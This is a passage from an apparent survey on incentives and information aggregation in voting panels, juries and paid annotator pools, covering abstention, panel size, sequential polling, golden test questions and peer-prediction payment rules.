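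### Abstention as a weight of zero

A rater who knows that she is uninformed can give herself a weight of zero by abstaining. She has a reason to do so even if voting takes no effort. Suppose she is thinking of voting for A. Her vote matters only if the options are tied or A is one vote behind. In a tie, she has no idea which option is better, so her vote makes no difference on average to the chance of a correct decision. If A is one vote behind and the other voters are informed, the extra vote for B is evidence that B is better. If each of them is right 60 percent of the time, B is better with a probability of 60 percent. Her vote for A would create a tie, and settling it by a coin toss would lower the chance of a correct decision to 50 percent.

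An uninformed voter whose vote decides the result will, on average, regret casting it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer named this problem the swing voter's curse in 1996, by analogy with the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize's value.

In 2013 McMurray extended the analysis to voters who are partly informed, to varying degrees. The same comparison of ties and near-ties shows who should vote. If the electorate is large and its exact size uncertain, a rater with accuracy q does best to vote when

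q/(1 − q) > √(Q/(1 − Q)),

where Q is the average accuracy of those who vote. In terms of log-odds weights, she should vote if her ideal weight is more than half that of a voter with average accuracy. She is in effect rounding her weight to one or zero. If those who vote are right 80 percent of the time on average, anyone below 67 percent should abstain. With accuracies spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, raters below 71 percent abstain and 59 percent of the electorate votes.

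This is the threshold that Revel and colleagues derived for adding two members to a panel, except that it uses the voters' average accuracy instead of the highest. Raters who know their own accuracy can therefore exclude themselves about as well as an organiser could. Some useful information is still lost, because a rater who is right 65 percent of the time abstains, whereas a weighted vote would have given her judgement a small weight.

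### When abstention replaces exclusion, and when it fails

Abstention has the most effect when information takes effort to acquire. In Martinelli's model of voluntary voting, if everyone is rational, those who can get informed with little effort do so and vote, and the rest abstain.

Return to the single check that settles the question for certain, with a cost spread evenly between zero and the full stake. If all the uninformed abstain, a check helps only if nobody else has checked, in which case it turns a coin toss into a certainty and is worth half the stake. With n raters on average and a cutoff cost c, measured as a share of the stake, equilibrium requires

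½·e^(−nc) = c.

| Panel size | Right if everyone must vote | Right if the uninformed abstain | Expected number who check when abstention is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 64.6% | 97.2% | 2.9 |
| 10,001 | 64.5% | 99.9% | 6.6 |
| 1,000,001 | 64.5% | 99.999% | 10.7 |

When raters can abstain, only about seven of the 10,001 check, compared with 37 when voting is compulsory, but no blind votes dilute theirs. Turnout falls towards zero as the panel grows, so a tiny turnout doesn't indicate a bad decision here. The organiser doesn't need to know anyone's skill, because each rater decides whether to check based on her own cost.

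In the running example, where raters also choose how much to learn, abstention helps but cannot overcome free riding. Solving the same kind of conditions for 10,001 raters gives about 15 who look and vote. They are right about 64 percent of the time, close to the 64.5 percent ceiling for a large panel of only the most skilled raters.

All this depends on the uninformed abstaining. Martinelli calls voters naive if they fail to consider what they could infer about the right answer from a close result. Such voters choose whichever option they lean towards, even when they know nothing. Suppose first that their votes split evenly. In the single-check example, a large panel's accuracy drops to 99 percent if 1 percent of its members vote blindly, to 92 percent if 10 percent do, and to 64.5 percent if all the uninformed do.

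Uninformed votes do far more damage if more of them lean one way than the other. The lead they give the favourite grows in proportion to the size of the panel, while the number of informed votes grows more slowly. Rational uninformed voters may then stop abstaining too. In Martinelli's model every voter has some bias, and an uninformed voter abstains only if the swing voter's curse outweighs her bias. When everyone who votes is informed and right 60 percent of the time, she abstains if her bias is worth less than about 10 percent of the value of a correct decision. At 90 percent accuracy, the limit is 50 percent. But if nearly all the votes come from uninformed people, the fact that an option is one vote behind is almost no evidence about which option is better, so even a slight bias is enough to make her vote. Martinelli proved that if all information is costly and a fixed share of voters,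 however small, is naive, the option with more supporters at the outset wins a large election whether or not it is better.

The result can still be restored if some voters learn at no cost which answer is likely correct and biases are small enough. Rational voters can then offset the naive voters' lean by voting against it. If 60 percent of people lean towards A and 40 percent towards B, this requires at least a sixth of all voters to be rational.

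Uninformed votes also do less harm when the electorate is balanced. *Aggregation of endogenous information in large elections* (Oliveros, 2013) models an election in which everyone must vote, and people differ in which mistake they fear more and in how much they care about mistakes. Those who fear one mistake much more than the other vote without gathering information, and among the rest, people who care more learn more. The paper shows that the majority can still find the right answer when the electorate is symmetric, because the two sides' uninformed votes cancel on average.

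People may also abstain because voting is inconvenient, and those who abstain for this reason are not necessarily the least informed. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) studies voters who already favour one option, most of them the better one, but who differ in how inconvenient they find voting. If they judge their chance of deciding the outcome realistically, only people who find voting almost effortless vote in a large electorate, and the side with more such people wins. For example, if 60 percent of a million people favour A, but only 200 find voting effortless and 120 of those favour B, then B will probably win.

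Turnout can remain substantial if people overestimate their influence in close races. Meir and Ghalme considered voters who believe that their chance of deciding the result is proportional to m^(−a)·n^(−b), up to some maximum, where m is the expected margin as a share of the votes and n is the number of voters. Apart from the equilibrium in which only people who find voting effortless vote, turnout settles where the race is nearly tied, with a margin that shrinks as n^(−b/a). Random variation in the vote shares shrinks as 1/√n, so the side that is ahead among those who vote wins reliably only if a is greater than 2b. Meir and Ghalme's text reverses this inequality, but their formula for the margin and their simulations both support the version given here. Voters must therefore respond strongly to a close race and only weakly to the size of the electorate. Even then, the winner is the option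 with more support among those willing to vote, which may not be the one that most people favour.

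## Panel size, order of voting and discussion

Weighting and abstention change whose votes count. An organiser can also choose how many raters to ask, how many votes a decision needs, the order in which raters answer and whether they discuss the question first. Nearly all the research on these choices assumes equally skilled raters, though a few results allow for some raters finding the work harder than others.

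### How many raters to ask

US judges have said that six-person juries are inferior to twelve-person juries. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, argued that the larger jury may make worse decisions because each juror has less reason to pay attention.

Guha (2017), in *Should Jurors Deliberate?*, has a version of the model that is easy to solve. Paying attention costs a juror a share h of the stake and reveals the truth. The jurors then talk, so one attentive juror is enough for a correct verdict. If nobody paid attention, they guess. (Mukhopadhaya assumed that such a jury always errs.) Suppose each of N jurors pays attention with probability a. One juror's attention matters only if all the others were inattentive, and it then raises the chance of a correct verdict from one half to one. She is willing to leave her choice to chance when

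½ × (1 − a)^(N−1) = h,

and the jury is then right with probability

1 − ½ × (2h)^(N/(N−1)).

If attention costs a tenth of the stake, a jury of six is right 92.8 percent of the time and a jury of twelve 91.4 percent. About 1.6 jurors pay attention on average in both cases, but the chance that nobody does rises from 14.5 to 17.3 percent. That chance never exceeds 20 percent, however large the jury, so even a very large jury is right at least 90 percent of the time.

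Spencer, Levine and Bag (2006), in *A note on: jury size and the free rider problem*, replied that jurors need not all behave alike. If everyone expects one particular juror to pay attention, she has good reason to do so, and in the example above the verdict is then always right. They found that, in general, accuracy reaches a maximum at some jury size and stays there as the jury grows. They added that the case for small juries is stronger if the jurors' effort counts against the benefit of correct verdicts. Guha doubts that jurors could settle on such an arrangement, because they don't talk before the trial and whoever does the work may want something in return. An organiser who can name the person in advance doesn't need the jurors to talk beforehand.

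Koriyama and Szentes found that the best panel size is finite and proved a limit on the harm an oversized panel can do. In their model, each member can buy one signal of fixed quality at a fixed price, and the panel makes the best possible use of those signals. Everyone buys as long as the last signal is worth its price to the member who buys it. On a larger panel, some members may buy for certain, some at random and the rest not at all. The best size is either the largest at which everyone buys or one more than that. They proved that any panel larger than the best size, even in its worst equilibrium, serves the group better than a panel two members smaller than the best size.

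In their numerical example, the best panel from a population of 100 has 12 members. A panel of ten is wrong about eight times in 10,000. If all 100 people join and each acquires information with the same probability, about 13 do so on average and the panel is wrong about five times in 10,000. An organiser who is unsure of the best size therefore loses little by choosing too large a panel.

The theorem requires that the gain from each further signal fall by a smaller and smaller proportion. Measurements with normally distributed noise meet this condition if the group has no initial leaning, but yes-or-no signals do not. When equally accurate raters each see a signal for A or B, adding a second signal never makes the decision more accurate, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. A panel of any size can then settle into a pattern where only one member looks, even if looking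 takes no effort.

Triossi's coin-toss result differs from the results above mainly because people who have not looked at the evidence still vote in his model, and their guesses swamp the informed votes. In the models above, they add nothing to the evidence and so do no harm. If looking costs a tenth of the stake, a very large jury that pools its information is right 90 percent of the time. If the same jurors vote in secret by simple majority and all follow the same strategy, none of them looks once there are 17 of them, and the jury is right half the time.

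Fixed-quality signals also help, as they did when raters could only run one conclusive check or skip it. Koriyama and Szentes, like Spencer and colleagues, let a few raters do the work for everyone, which Triossi's theorem does not allow.

Equal skill matters less here. Although the single check took some raters more effort than others, a large panel was almost always right when raters abstained instead of guessing.

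Spreading work over more people can reduce accuracy even when nobody shirks. In *More, better or different?*, Arrhenius and Markström (2024) considered an organiser with a fixed budget of working hours. Suppose each hour raises a rater's accuracy by two percentage points, starting from 50 percent. With twelve hours, one rater reaches 74 percent. Three raters with four hours each reach 58 percent, and their majority vote is right only 62 percent of the time. The three can do better than the single rater only if working as a group makes each of them learn more than twice as fast. They do at least as well at every budget if they learn more than three times as fast.

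### How many votes a decision should need

Some panels require unanimity to depart from the status quo. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, found that a rule close to unanimity can be the best choice only if each member's information is accurate enough. This holds whatever the information costs and whichever mistake the members fear more.

The reason is again the chance that one vote decides the outcome. If change requires a unanimous vote, a member's vote matters only when all the others vote for change. The table gives the chance of this for a member of a panel of seven, assuming that the other six vote as their signals suggest and that change is equally likely to be right or wrong.

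| Accuracy of each member | One vote decides under simple majority | One vote decides under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27.6% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 8.2% | 13.1% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 36.8% |

Under unanimity, a member's vote matters only if all the others agree. This rarely happens when members have weak evidence, so each has little reason to examine it. Members with strong evidence usually do agree, so each knows that her vote may well decide the outcome.

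Even when members are accurate, requiring unanimity makes sense only if one dissent should be enough to block a change. Suppose seven members are each right 80 percent of the time, and six favour change while one opposes it. The odds that change is right are then about 1,000 to 1, so keeping the status quo makes sense only if a wrong change would be more than 1,000 times as bad as a missed one.

Persico's main model has identical members. According to the abstract of an earlier version, Persico (2000), *Consensus and the Accuracy of Signals*, the results still hold when members differ. Differences in what members want may change which voting rule is best, though. In *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, Zhao (2018) lets a designer choose members with different biases, and the best committee uses a unanimity rule. One moderately biased member casts the decisive vote, and the others, who are strongly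 biased the other way, supply information.

### Wasting some information on purpose

Persico considered only rules that require a certain number of votes. Among these, the best rule also makes the best statistical use of the signals. Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, allowed any rule, including ones that sometimes decide at random. They showed that if gathering information takes little enough effort, and more people are available than would gather it under the best statistical rule, the designer does better by committing to a rule that wastes some of the information.

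For example, suppose that each rater can pay 5 percent of the stake to look at the case closely, which raises her accuracy from 50 to 80 percent. On a panel of three that decides by majority, the other two split 32 percent of the time if they both look, so looking is worth 0.32 × 0.3 = 9.6 percent of the stake to her. All three look, and the panel is right 89.6 percent of the time. On a panel of five, the other four split evenly only 15.4 percent of the time if they all look. Looking is then worth 4.6 percent of the stake, which is less than it costs, so there is no equilibrium in which all five look.

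Suppose the organiser announces that the majority will prevail if the vote is 5–0 or 4–1, but that a coin will settle about a fifth of 3–2 votes. A rater who guesses instead of looking will often turn a 4–1 vote into a 3–2 vote. Under simple majority this doesn't change the decision, but now a coin toss could reverse a good one. The extra risk makes looking worth the effort, so all five look, and the panel is right 92.6 percent of the time. That is 1.6 percentage points lower than if the panel always followed the majority of five informed raters, but three points higher than the majority of three.

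On a panel of five, random decisions after close votes encourage effort only if each informed rater is right more than about 72 percent of the time. When raters are less accurate, one who guesses is more likely to face an even split among the others, and a coin toss makes the raters' votes matter less. Gerardi and Yariv found that any deliberate waste of information is best placed near an even split when signals are very accurate, but in some cases at a unanimous vote when they are very weak.

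For any given cost and accuracy, even the best rule of this kind has a panel size beyond which adding more people does not help.

The organiser must also stick to the rule. After a 3–2 vote, everyone would rather follow the majority than toss the coin, and if the raters expect the organiser to give in, the rule loses its effect. Koriyama and Szentes think groups often can't make such commitments, so they consider only panels that use their information efficiently. An organiser who can see who has looked at the evidence can avoid wasting information by threatening to decide against the evidence if anyone shirks. If the threat works, she never has to carry it out.

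### Asking one rater at a time

Gershkov and Szentes (2009), in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, showed that the best procedure for a group with identical preferences is sequential. The organiser asks randomly chosen members, one at a time, to gather information and report it, and stops once there is enough evidence. The organiser does not tell members their place in the sequence or what others have reported.

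Take three raters who will each be right 80 percent of the time if they look. If all three vote at once, each one's vote decides the outcome 32 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the organiser asks them one by one in random order and stops as soon as two agree. The third rater in the sequence hears from her only when the first two disagree, so a given rater gets the request with probability

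1/3 + 1/3 + (1/3 × 0.32) = 0.773.

The organiser always asks her if the other two would split, whatever her place in the order. Once the organiser has asked her, the chance that her report decides the outcome is therefore 0.32/0.773, or 41 percent. She is willing to pay up to 12.4 percent of the stake to look, compared with 9.6 percent when everyone votes at once. The decision is as accurate as before, but the organiser needs only 2.3 reports on average instead of three.

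A rater who is asked to report can infer that the outcome is not yet settled, which gives her more reason to examine the item. Hiding the order gives all three raters the same added incentive. If they knew their places, the third would know that her report was decisive, but the first would have no more reason to examine the item than in a simultaneous vote.

The same method makes five raters look in the earlier example, where looking costs 5 percent of the stake.

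| Procedure | Average number who look | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Three vote at once, simple majority | 3 | 89.6% |
| Five vote at once, a coin settles about a fifth of 3–2 votes | 5 | 92.6% |
| Five in random order, stopping when three agree | 3.6 | 94.2% |

In the last row, the organiser stops at 3–0, 3–1 or 3–2, so the lead she requires falls as more reports come in. Gershkov and Szentes found that the certainty required for a decision also falls with each report in the best scheme among those that always choose the option the evidence favours. If the organiser kept asking until the evidence was overwhelming, later reports would usually correct an error caused by a guess, so raters would have less reason to make an effort. Schemes that always follow the evidence are the best available when signals are weak enough. When gathering information takes little enough effort, deliberately wasting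 some of the evidence again does better.

Hidden, sequential requests also have an advantage when raters don't share a stake. *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information* (Shen, 2025) studies equally able advisers who each want the client to hire them. The client again does best by approaching them one at a time, without revealing what has happened so far, and hiring as soon as possible.

### Whom to ask first when costs differ

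A random order makes sense when the raters are interchangeable. If some find the work harder, the organiser can approach them only when their reports matter most. Suppose that looking takes effort worth 5 percent of the stake for two of the three raters and 25 percent for the third. In a simultaneous vote, or in a random order with hidden places, the third rater would refuse to look. If the organiser goes to the other two first and approaches the third only to break a tie, the third rater knows that her report will decide the outcome. Raising her accuracy from 50 to 80 percent is then worth 30 percent of the stake, so she looks. The panel is right 89.6 percent of the time and needs the third rater in only 32 percent of cases.

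Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Overcoming free riding in multi-party computations*, proved a similar result for groups whose members each hold a different fact. In one of their examples, eleven members of an economics department each read one of a job candidate's papers, and the department wants to make an offer if most of the papers are good. If the organiser must fix the order in advance, she need only consider asking members in order from lowest cost to highest.

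When effort is equally costly for all raters, asking them in turn brings no benefit in the model. The order is fixed, so the same person always goes first and has no more reason to look than in a simultaneous vote.

The advice changes if everyone hears every reply and the organiser can choose the next person as she goes. In *Sequential Information Elicitation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz showed that she should then pick the member for whom looking takes the most effort, among those still willing to look. This saves the members who need less effort for later stages, when a single reply may matter less and only they would be willing.

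Both results concern groups that want to compute an answer with certainty from separate facts. When raters instead give noisy opinions about one fact, the rater who needs the least effort may not be the most accurate, and raters may change how carefully they look. The literature has no general rule for that case.

### Discussion before the vote

Discussion lets people who have not looked at the evidence follow those who have, but it also gives them less reason to look. Guha compared the two effects by letting the same jurors either talk before deciding or vote in secret by simple majority. Brazil's seven-member criminal juries use the second method. The table shows how often the jury is right when attention costs 10 or 2 percent of the stake.

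| Jurors | Secret vote, cost 10% | Discussion, cost 10% | Secret vote, cost 2% | Discussion, cost 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.5% | 95.5% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 92.4% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 15 | 62.4% | 91.1% | 97.2% | 98.4% |

On a jury of three where attention costs 10 percent of the stake, each juror pays attention 77 percent of the time before a secret vote but only 55 percent before a discussion, because one attentive colleague can then determine the verdict. On larger juries, guesses in a secret vote do more harm than the extra attention does good. Discussion is therefore better above a certain jury size, which is larger when attention costs less. If attention costs more than about 13 percent of the stake, discussion is better at every size.

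Jurors prefer discussion even when a secret vote is more accurate. After effort is subtracted, each member of the jury of three is left with 90 percent of the stake under discussion and 89 percent under a secret vote. Discussion is always more accurate than a secret vote that must be unanimous.

In Guha's model, jurors are equally skilled, and those who pay attention learn the truth with certainty. An extension to imperfect signals assumes that one correct signal is enough for a correct verdict, which is hard to justify when other jurors have seen opposite signals.

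*Information Acquisition in Deliberative Democracies* (Domènech-Gironell, Lorecchio and Tejada, 2024) avoids this problem by adding free discussion to Martinelli's model, where equally skilled raters choose how much to learn. The raters all want the right answer, so nobody gains by lying. Each rater reports what they saw and how carefully they looked, and the others believe the report.

If all the raters have learned the same amount, discussion does not change the outcome, because the pooled evidence favours the option with more signals, which would have won the vote anyway. But discussion gives each rater a new incentive to learn much more than the others, because they will then follow her and she will decide the outcome alone.

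With three raters, a stake of 1 and a cost of a·x² for signal quality x, this temptation eliminates the equal-effort equilibrium when a is 1 or less. Another equilibrium always exists, in which one rater acts as the expert and the others learn nothing. The expert does what she would do if she were deciding alone. When a is 1 or less, she learns the answer with certainty. When a is 2, she is right 75 percent of the time, compared with 67.4 percent for three raters who share the work equally.

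Relying on one expert can make a panel less accurate. In the earlier example with cubic costs and a stake of 0.1875, it would cut the accuracy of a panel of 10,001 from 97 to 75 percent. Domènech-Gironell and colleagues proved that both patterns can occur on the same panel if information is costly enough, so the outcome depends on what the raters expect of one another.

The proofs assume equal skill, but the reasoning about a single expert also works in the running example, where raters with cost 2x² + αx differ in skill. If 10,001 of them talk before voting and the most skilled one acts as the expert, the panel is right 75 percent of the time instead of 50.06 percent. The other raters then have no reason to look for themselves.

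Discussion does not guarantee that the most skilled rater will do the work. If the raters expect someone of type α to be the expert, that person will be right with probability 3/4 − α/4, so a lower α means more skill. The most skilled rater would be right 75 percent of the time, but her payoff after subtracting her effort would be only 62.5 percent of the stake. She therefore leaves the work to the expected expert if that person's α is below one half, and the panel may be right little more than 62.5 percent of the time. An organiser who knows which rater is most skilled can prevent this by naming her as the expert before anyone starts.

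## Paying raters for accuracy

Restricting, weighting or reordering a panel changes each rater's chance of deciding the outcome. Payment can give raters a reason to learn regardless of that chance. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) argue in *Eliciting Informed Preferences* that voting systems alone give people little reason to learn about their options, so a majority may choose something its members would reject if they knew more.

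### A bonus that does not shrink

Suppose the organiser will eventually find out which option was better, and promises a bonus b to every rater who voted for it, whatever the group decided. A rater with signal quality x expects to receive b × (1/2 + x). Each further unit of quality is therefore worth b in addition to p × r, and she learns until

p × r + b = C_x(x, α).

Like a rater's pride in being right, the bonus does not shrink as the panel grows, but here the organiser chooses its size.

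In the running example, the cost is 2x² + αx, the stake is 1, and types α are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A rater looks if α is below p + b. If p + b is at most 1, average quality is (p + b)²/8. With 101 raters and a bonus b of half a stake, p is about 0.059 and average quality is about 0.039. Compared with no bonus, the share of raters who look rises from 8 percent to about 56 percent, and the majority is right 78 percent of the time instead of 50.6 percent.

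| Panel size | Right without a bonus | Right with a bonus of 0.5 | Expected bonus bill, in stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 75% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 54.6% | 67.4% | 0.9 |
| 101 | 50.6% | 78% | 27 |
| 1,001 | 50.2% | 97.8% | 266 |
| 10,001 | 50.06% | over 99.99% | 2,657 |

Going from one rater to three still lowers accuracy, because each rater has less influence on the result and so makes less effort, which outweighs the benefit of two more votes. On large panels, the bonus provides nearly all the incentive, so each rater's effort stops falling and adding raters improves accuracy, as in Condorcet's theorem.

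Small bonuses do little to improve accuracy when raters differ in skill, because average quality depends on the square of the incentive. On the panel of 101, a bonus of 0.25 brings accuracy to only 61 percent, while a bonus of 1 brings it above 99 percent.

### What the bonus buys

The bill of 27 stakes for 101 raters is high compared with the effort it produces, which costs the raters about 1.5 stakes in total. A rater who guesses still collects the bonus half the time, so the organiser would pay about 25 stakes even if they all guessed. The 101 raters together gain about 28 stakes from the better decisions, barely more than the bill.

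The organiser can spend less by paying fewer people. Offering a bonus of 2 stakes to one rater, chosen at random, always gets the right answer, because she learns it for certain whatever her type. Her incentive is 1 + 2 = 3, and even for the least skilled type the last bit of certainty has a marginal cost of 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3.

Choosing skilled raters also buys more accuracy for the same money. If the organiser offers the bonus of 0.5 to the 101 most skilled people in a pool of 10,001, their majority vote is right more than 99 percent of the time, at a cost of about 32 stakes.

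Fines would lower the bill too. Suppose the organiser pays raters a quarter of a stake for a right vote and fines them the same amount for a wrong one. The difference between a right and a wrong vote is still half a stake, so the raters make the same effort, but the expected bill falls from 27 stakes to about 2. If the fine were slightly larger than the reward, guessing would lose money on average, and raters who had not looked would abstain if the rules allowed it. If all of the roughly 57 raters who look still vote, the panel is right about 86 percent of the time. But real raters may refuse a job that can leave them owing money, especially if they dislike risk.

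A flat fee gives raters no reason to learn more, because they receive the same amount however little they learn. Sharing 27 stakes equally among the 101 raters costs as much as the bonus scheme but leaves accuracy at 50.6 percent. A flat fee does encourage people to take part, which helps if the organiser can't otherwise fill the panel but does harm if the people it attracts then guess.

### Paying a committee without knowing the answer

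Often the organiser never learns the right answer, or learns it too late to base payments on it. If she can observe effort, the group can share the cost of that effort. *Appointed Learning for the Common Good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2020) analyses a population that gives the vote to a committee and splits the committee's costs equally among everyone. This is practical when members have to show their work, as scientific referees do when they write reports. The paper uses Martinelli's model with equally skilled people.

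In their example, each of 21 people has the cost function 30x² and a stake of 1. If one person decides for everyone and bears a twenty-first of the cost, she learns until her marginal cost, 60x/21, equals her stake. That gives x = 0.35, and she is right 85 percent of the time. With the same cost sharing, a committee of three is right 73 percent of the time and a committee of all 21 is right 69 percent. If the 21 each bore their own costs, they would be right only 51 percent of the time.

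Sharing the cost of effort makes a lone decider weigh the whole group's benefit against the whole cost, but members of a larger committee still free ride. Gersbach and colleagues proved that when the cost of reaching quality x is proportional to x^b, with b above 1 and no more than 2, a committee of one is always the most accurate. If b is above 2 and information is expensive enough, larger committees can do better, for the same reason as without payment.

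The published paper, *Appointed learning for the common good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2022), keeps only the case where effort is private. The organiser sees the vote count but not how each member voted, and pays every committee member the same amount, which depends on the winning margin. The rest of the population funds these payments.

The simplest scheme pays each member a bonus if the vote is unanimous. If all the other members have learned the answer for certain, the vote is unanimous exactly when the last member is right. The bonus therefore gives her the same incentive as a bonus for being right. If it is at least C′(1/2), the marginal cost of the last small gain in certainty, she learns the answer for certain too.

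The committee needs at least three members, because one person always agrees with herself and would collect the bonus without looking. Three is also the best size when certainty is attainable, since any further member would repeat the others' work. In the running example, a bonus of 3 stakes is enough for raters of every type, so three raters would cost the organiser 9 stakes, which is 7 more than one rater whose answer the organiser can check.

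Larger committees can also end up in an equilibrium with less effort. Gersbach and colleagues give an example with five members, the cost function 3x³ + 2x² and a bonus of C′(1/2) = 4.25. In one equilibrium every member is certain to be right, but in another each is right about 74 percent of the time, so the majority is right about 89 percent of the time. Even the better equilibrium is fragile. If the others' accuracy falls by one percentage point, a unanimous vote becomes less likely and each member's best reply is to lower their own accuracy by about 1.3 points. With three members and the same bonus, the only equilibrium is the one in which every member is certain to be right.

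A higher bonus removes the worse equilibrium on larger committees, but the bonus that the paper proves sufficient grows almost fourfold with every two members added. Fining members after a narrow vote also removes this equilibrium on committees of seven or more. The organiser can set the payments so that no money changes hands when everyone is right, but a few honest mistakes could then cost members a lot.

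If nobody can become certain with finite effort, the scheme instead pays the same reward for any margin above one vote. The committee's accuracy then approaches 100% as the committee grows, even if its share of the population shrinks towards zero.

None of these payments depends on the truth, so members could be unanimous without looking if they all agreed to vote for A. The model rules this out by assuming that anyone who has learned nothing votes at random. The paper's justification is that anonymous members would find it hard to collude. The blockchain service Kleros relies on anonymity in a similar way. It draws jurors at random to settle disputes and pays those who vote with the majority, so jurors who expect the others to favour one side have a reason to vote for it too.

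Camara and colleagues propose a different use of the vote margin. Each person predicts the margin before voting, and the organiser pays generously for accurate predictions. The majority still decides. The payment gives each person a reason to learn whatever will influence the others' votes. Once she can't improve her prediction, her remaining errors are unrelated to the others', so the errors cancel in a large group.

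In favourable equilibria, the paper's mechanisms choose nearly the best option for the group. In every equilibrium, they do at least about as well as picking the option that looked better at the outset, which ordinary voting does not guarantee. They require a large panel and an unlimited budget, and the simple version with betting on the margin also needs strong assumptions about the voters.

### When some answers are known

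Organisers who have thousands of items to label can often find the right answer for a few of them. They can mix these test items with the rest and pay for accuracy on them alone. If one item in 20 is a test and raters can't tell which, a bonus of 10 stakes for each correct test answer gives the same average incentive as paying half a stake for every correct answer.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* for people who label data for language models, for example by choosing the better of two replies. The company pays an annotator a base wage, estimates her quality from n hidden test items, called golden questions, and adds a bonus if the estimate passes a set threshold.

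The number of test items matters because annotators are risk-averse in the model and have to be compensated for the chance that bad luck will cost them the bonus. If they cared only about average pay, as the raters in the running example do, a single test item would be enough. With risk-averse annotators, the company does worse than it would if it could observe and dictate their quality. The paper proves that this shortfall shrinks in proportion to

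1/√(n log n),

and that no bonus test of this kind can guarantee a faster rate. Raising the number of test items from 25 to 100 therefore cuts the shortfall by a factor of only about 2.4. If annotators kept their quality fixed, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially. A test that was wrong 10 percent of the time with 25 items would be wrong only about 0.01 percent of the time with 100.

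The rate is slow because annotators adjust their effort to the test. Suppose the pass mark is 80 percent. With 50 test items, an annotator with 90 percent accuracy has a 99 percent chance of passing, and one with 85 percent accuracy has an 88 percent chance. With 200 items, the second annotator's chance rises to about 98 percent. The longer test measures accuracy better, but it also makes it safer for an annotator to let her accuracy drop from 90 to 85 percent. To keep her at 90 percent, the company has to move the pass mark closer to 90, where luck again has a large effect on whether she passes.

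Liu and colleagues draw two criteria for good test items from the model. The answers should be certain, because even a careful annotator can easily disagree with the key on a pair of replies that divides people evenly. The test items should also look like the rest of the items, or annotators will be careful only when they recognise a test. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred test items.

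To find items whose answers were certain, the researchers used a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two replies people will prefer. They chose the pairs whose predictions were furthest from 50–50. For the tenth of pairs furthest from 50–50, the predictions matched the human labels more than 90 percent of the time on most of the six data sets they examined.

The two criteria conflict because the pairs with the most certain answers are usually also the easiest. An annotator who reads quickly may get all of these pairs right and still do poor work on close comparisons. The reward model may also share a bias with the people whose choices it was trained on, and the test would then reward annotators for that bias.

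In an experiment on the recruitment platform Prolific, 90 annotators worked on preference data that contained either golden questions or items with an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. The researchers compared annotators who passed every test item with those who missed at least one. The difference in accuracy on the remaining items was larger with golden questions, so these were better at identifying careful annotators. This comparison does not measure how much harder people work when a bonus depends on the test.

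Annotators can also defeat hidden tests by telling one another which items are tests. The fewer test items the company has, the more often it has to reuse them and the easier they are to spot.

### When no answers are known

Checking enough answers to motivate raters can take a lot of work. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, considered random checks too wasteful at the scale of online labelling and devised a payment rule that uses only the raters' own reports. Rules of this kind, which score each rater against her peers, are called peer prediction.

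Paying raters simply for agreeing would encourage them all to give the same answer without looking. Dasgupta and Ghosh prevent this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Suppose raters label posts as clean or abusive. To score a rater on one post, the organiser picks another rater who labelled the same post and calculates

payment = A − [f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g)].

A is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The values f and g are the shares of other posts that each rater called clean, counting only posts that they did not both label. The term in brackets is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random at her usual rate.

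Suppose 80 percent of posts are clean and both raters are right 90 percent of the time. They agree on 82 percent of posts, because either both are right (81 percent) or both are wrong (1 percent). Each calls 74 percent of posts clean, so they would agree by chance on 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5 percent. The average payment is the difference, 0.205.

If both raters always answered "clean", they would agree on every post, but chance agreement would also be 100 percent, so they would earn nothing. A rater who chooses labels at random also earns nothing on average, whatever share of posts she calls clean. The organiser can multiply all payments by a constant so that 0.205 of a unit is worth more than the effort of looking.

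The rule also works for raters of unequal skill. If a share h of posts is clean and the two raters have accuracies q₁ and q₂, the average payment is

2 × (2q₁ − 1) × (2q₂ − 1) × h × (1 − h).

A more accurate rater earns more when paired with any peer who is better than chance. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if every rater's accuracy at full effort is above one half, full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium. If raters also have no reason to treat one item differently from another, no other equilibrium pays any of them more. The organiser doesn't need to know how skilled anyone is, but she has to assign peers so that raters can't predict on which items their peer will be less accurate.

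These guarantees treat effort as all or nothing, or assume that accuracy and cost rise linearly with it. When raters can adjust their effort as in the running example, the formula makes a rater's reward for learning depend on how much her peers have learned. Suppose the two options are equally likely to be right on each question and the organiser pays 3 stakes per unit. One more unit of quality is then worth, in stakes, 6 times the average quality of a rater's peers. If her peers are all certain to be right, it is worth 3 stakes, and raters of every type learn the answer for certain. If they mostly guess, it is worth almost nothing. The panel of 101 can therefore also settle at an accuracy of 50.7 percent, barely above the 50.6 percent it reaches without pay.

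A few trusted raters can prevent this. Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that if every rater has some chance of being compared with someone who always looks and reports honestly, large enough payments rule out the equilibrium in which none of the other raters look. The organiser doesn't need to know who the trusted raters are. In the running example, comparing raters a tenth of the time with someone who is certain to be right raises the accuracy of the low-effort panel from 50.7 to about 81 percent. The rarer the trusted raters are, the larger the payments have to be.

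Shared shortcuts are harder to deal with. Suppose 30 percent of posts contain a swear word, and raters call exactly those posts abusive. They always agree, while chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent, so each earns 0.42. That is twice what the careful raters earn, for much less work. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters don't know who their peers are, which makes it difficult to agree on a shortcut in advance. But raters can find an obvious shortcut independently, and the rule rewards agreement whether it comes from a shortcut or from careful judgement.

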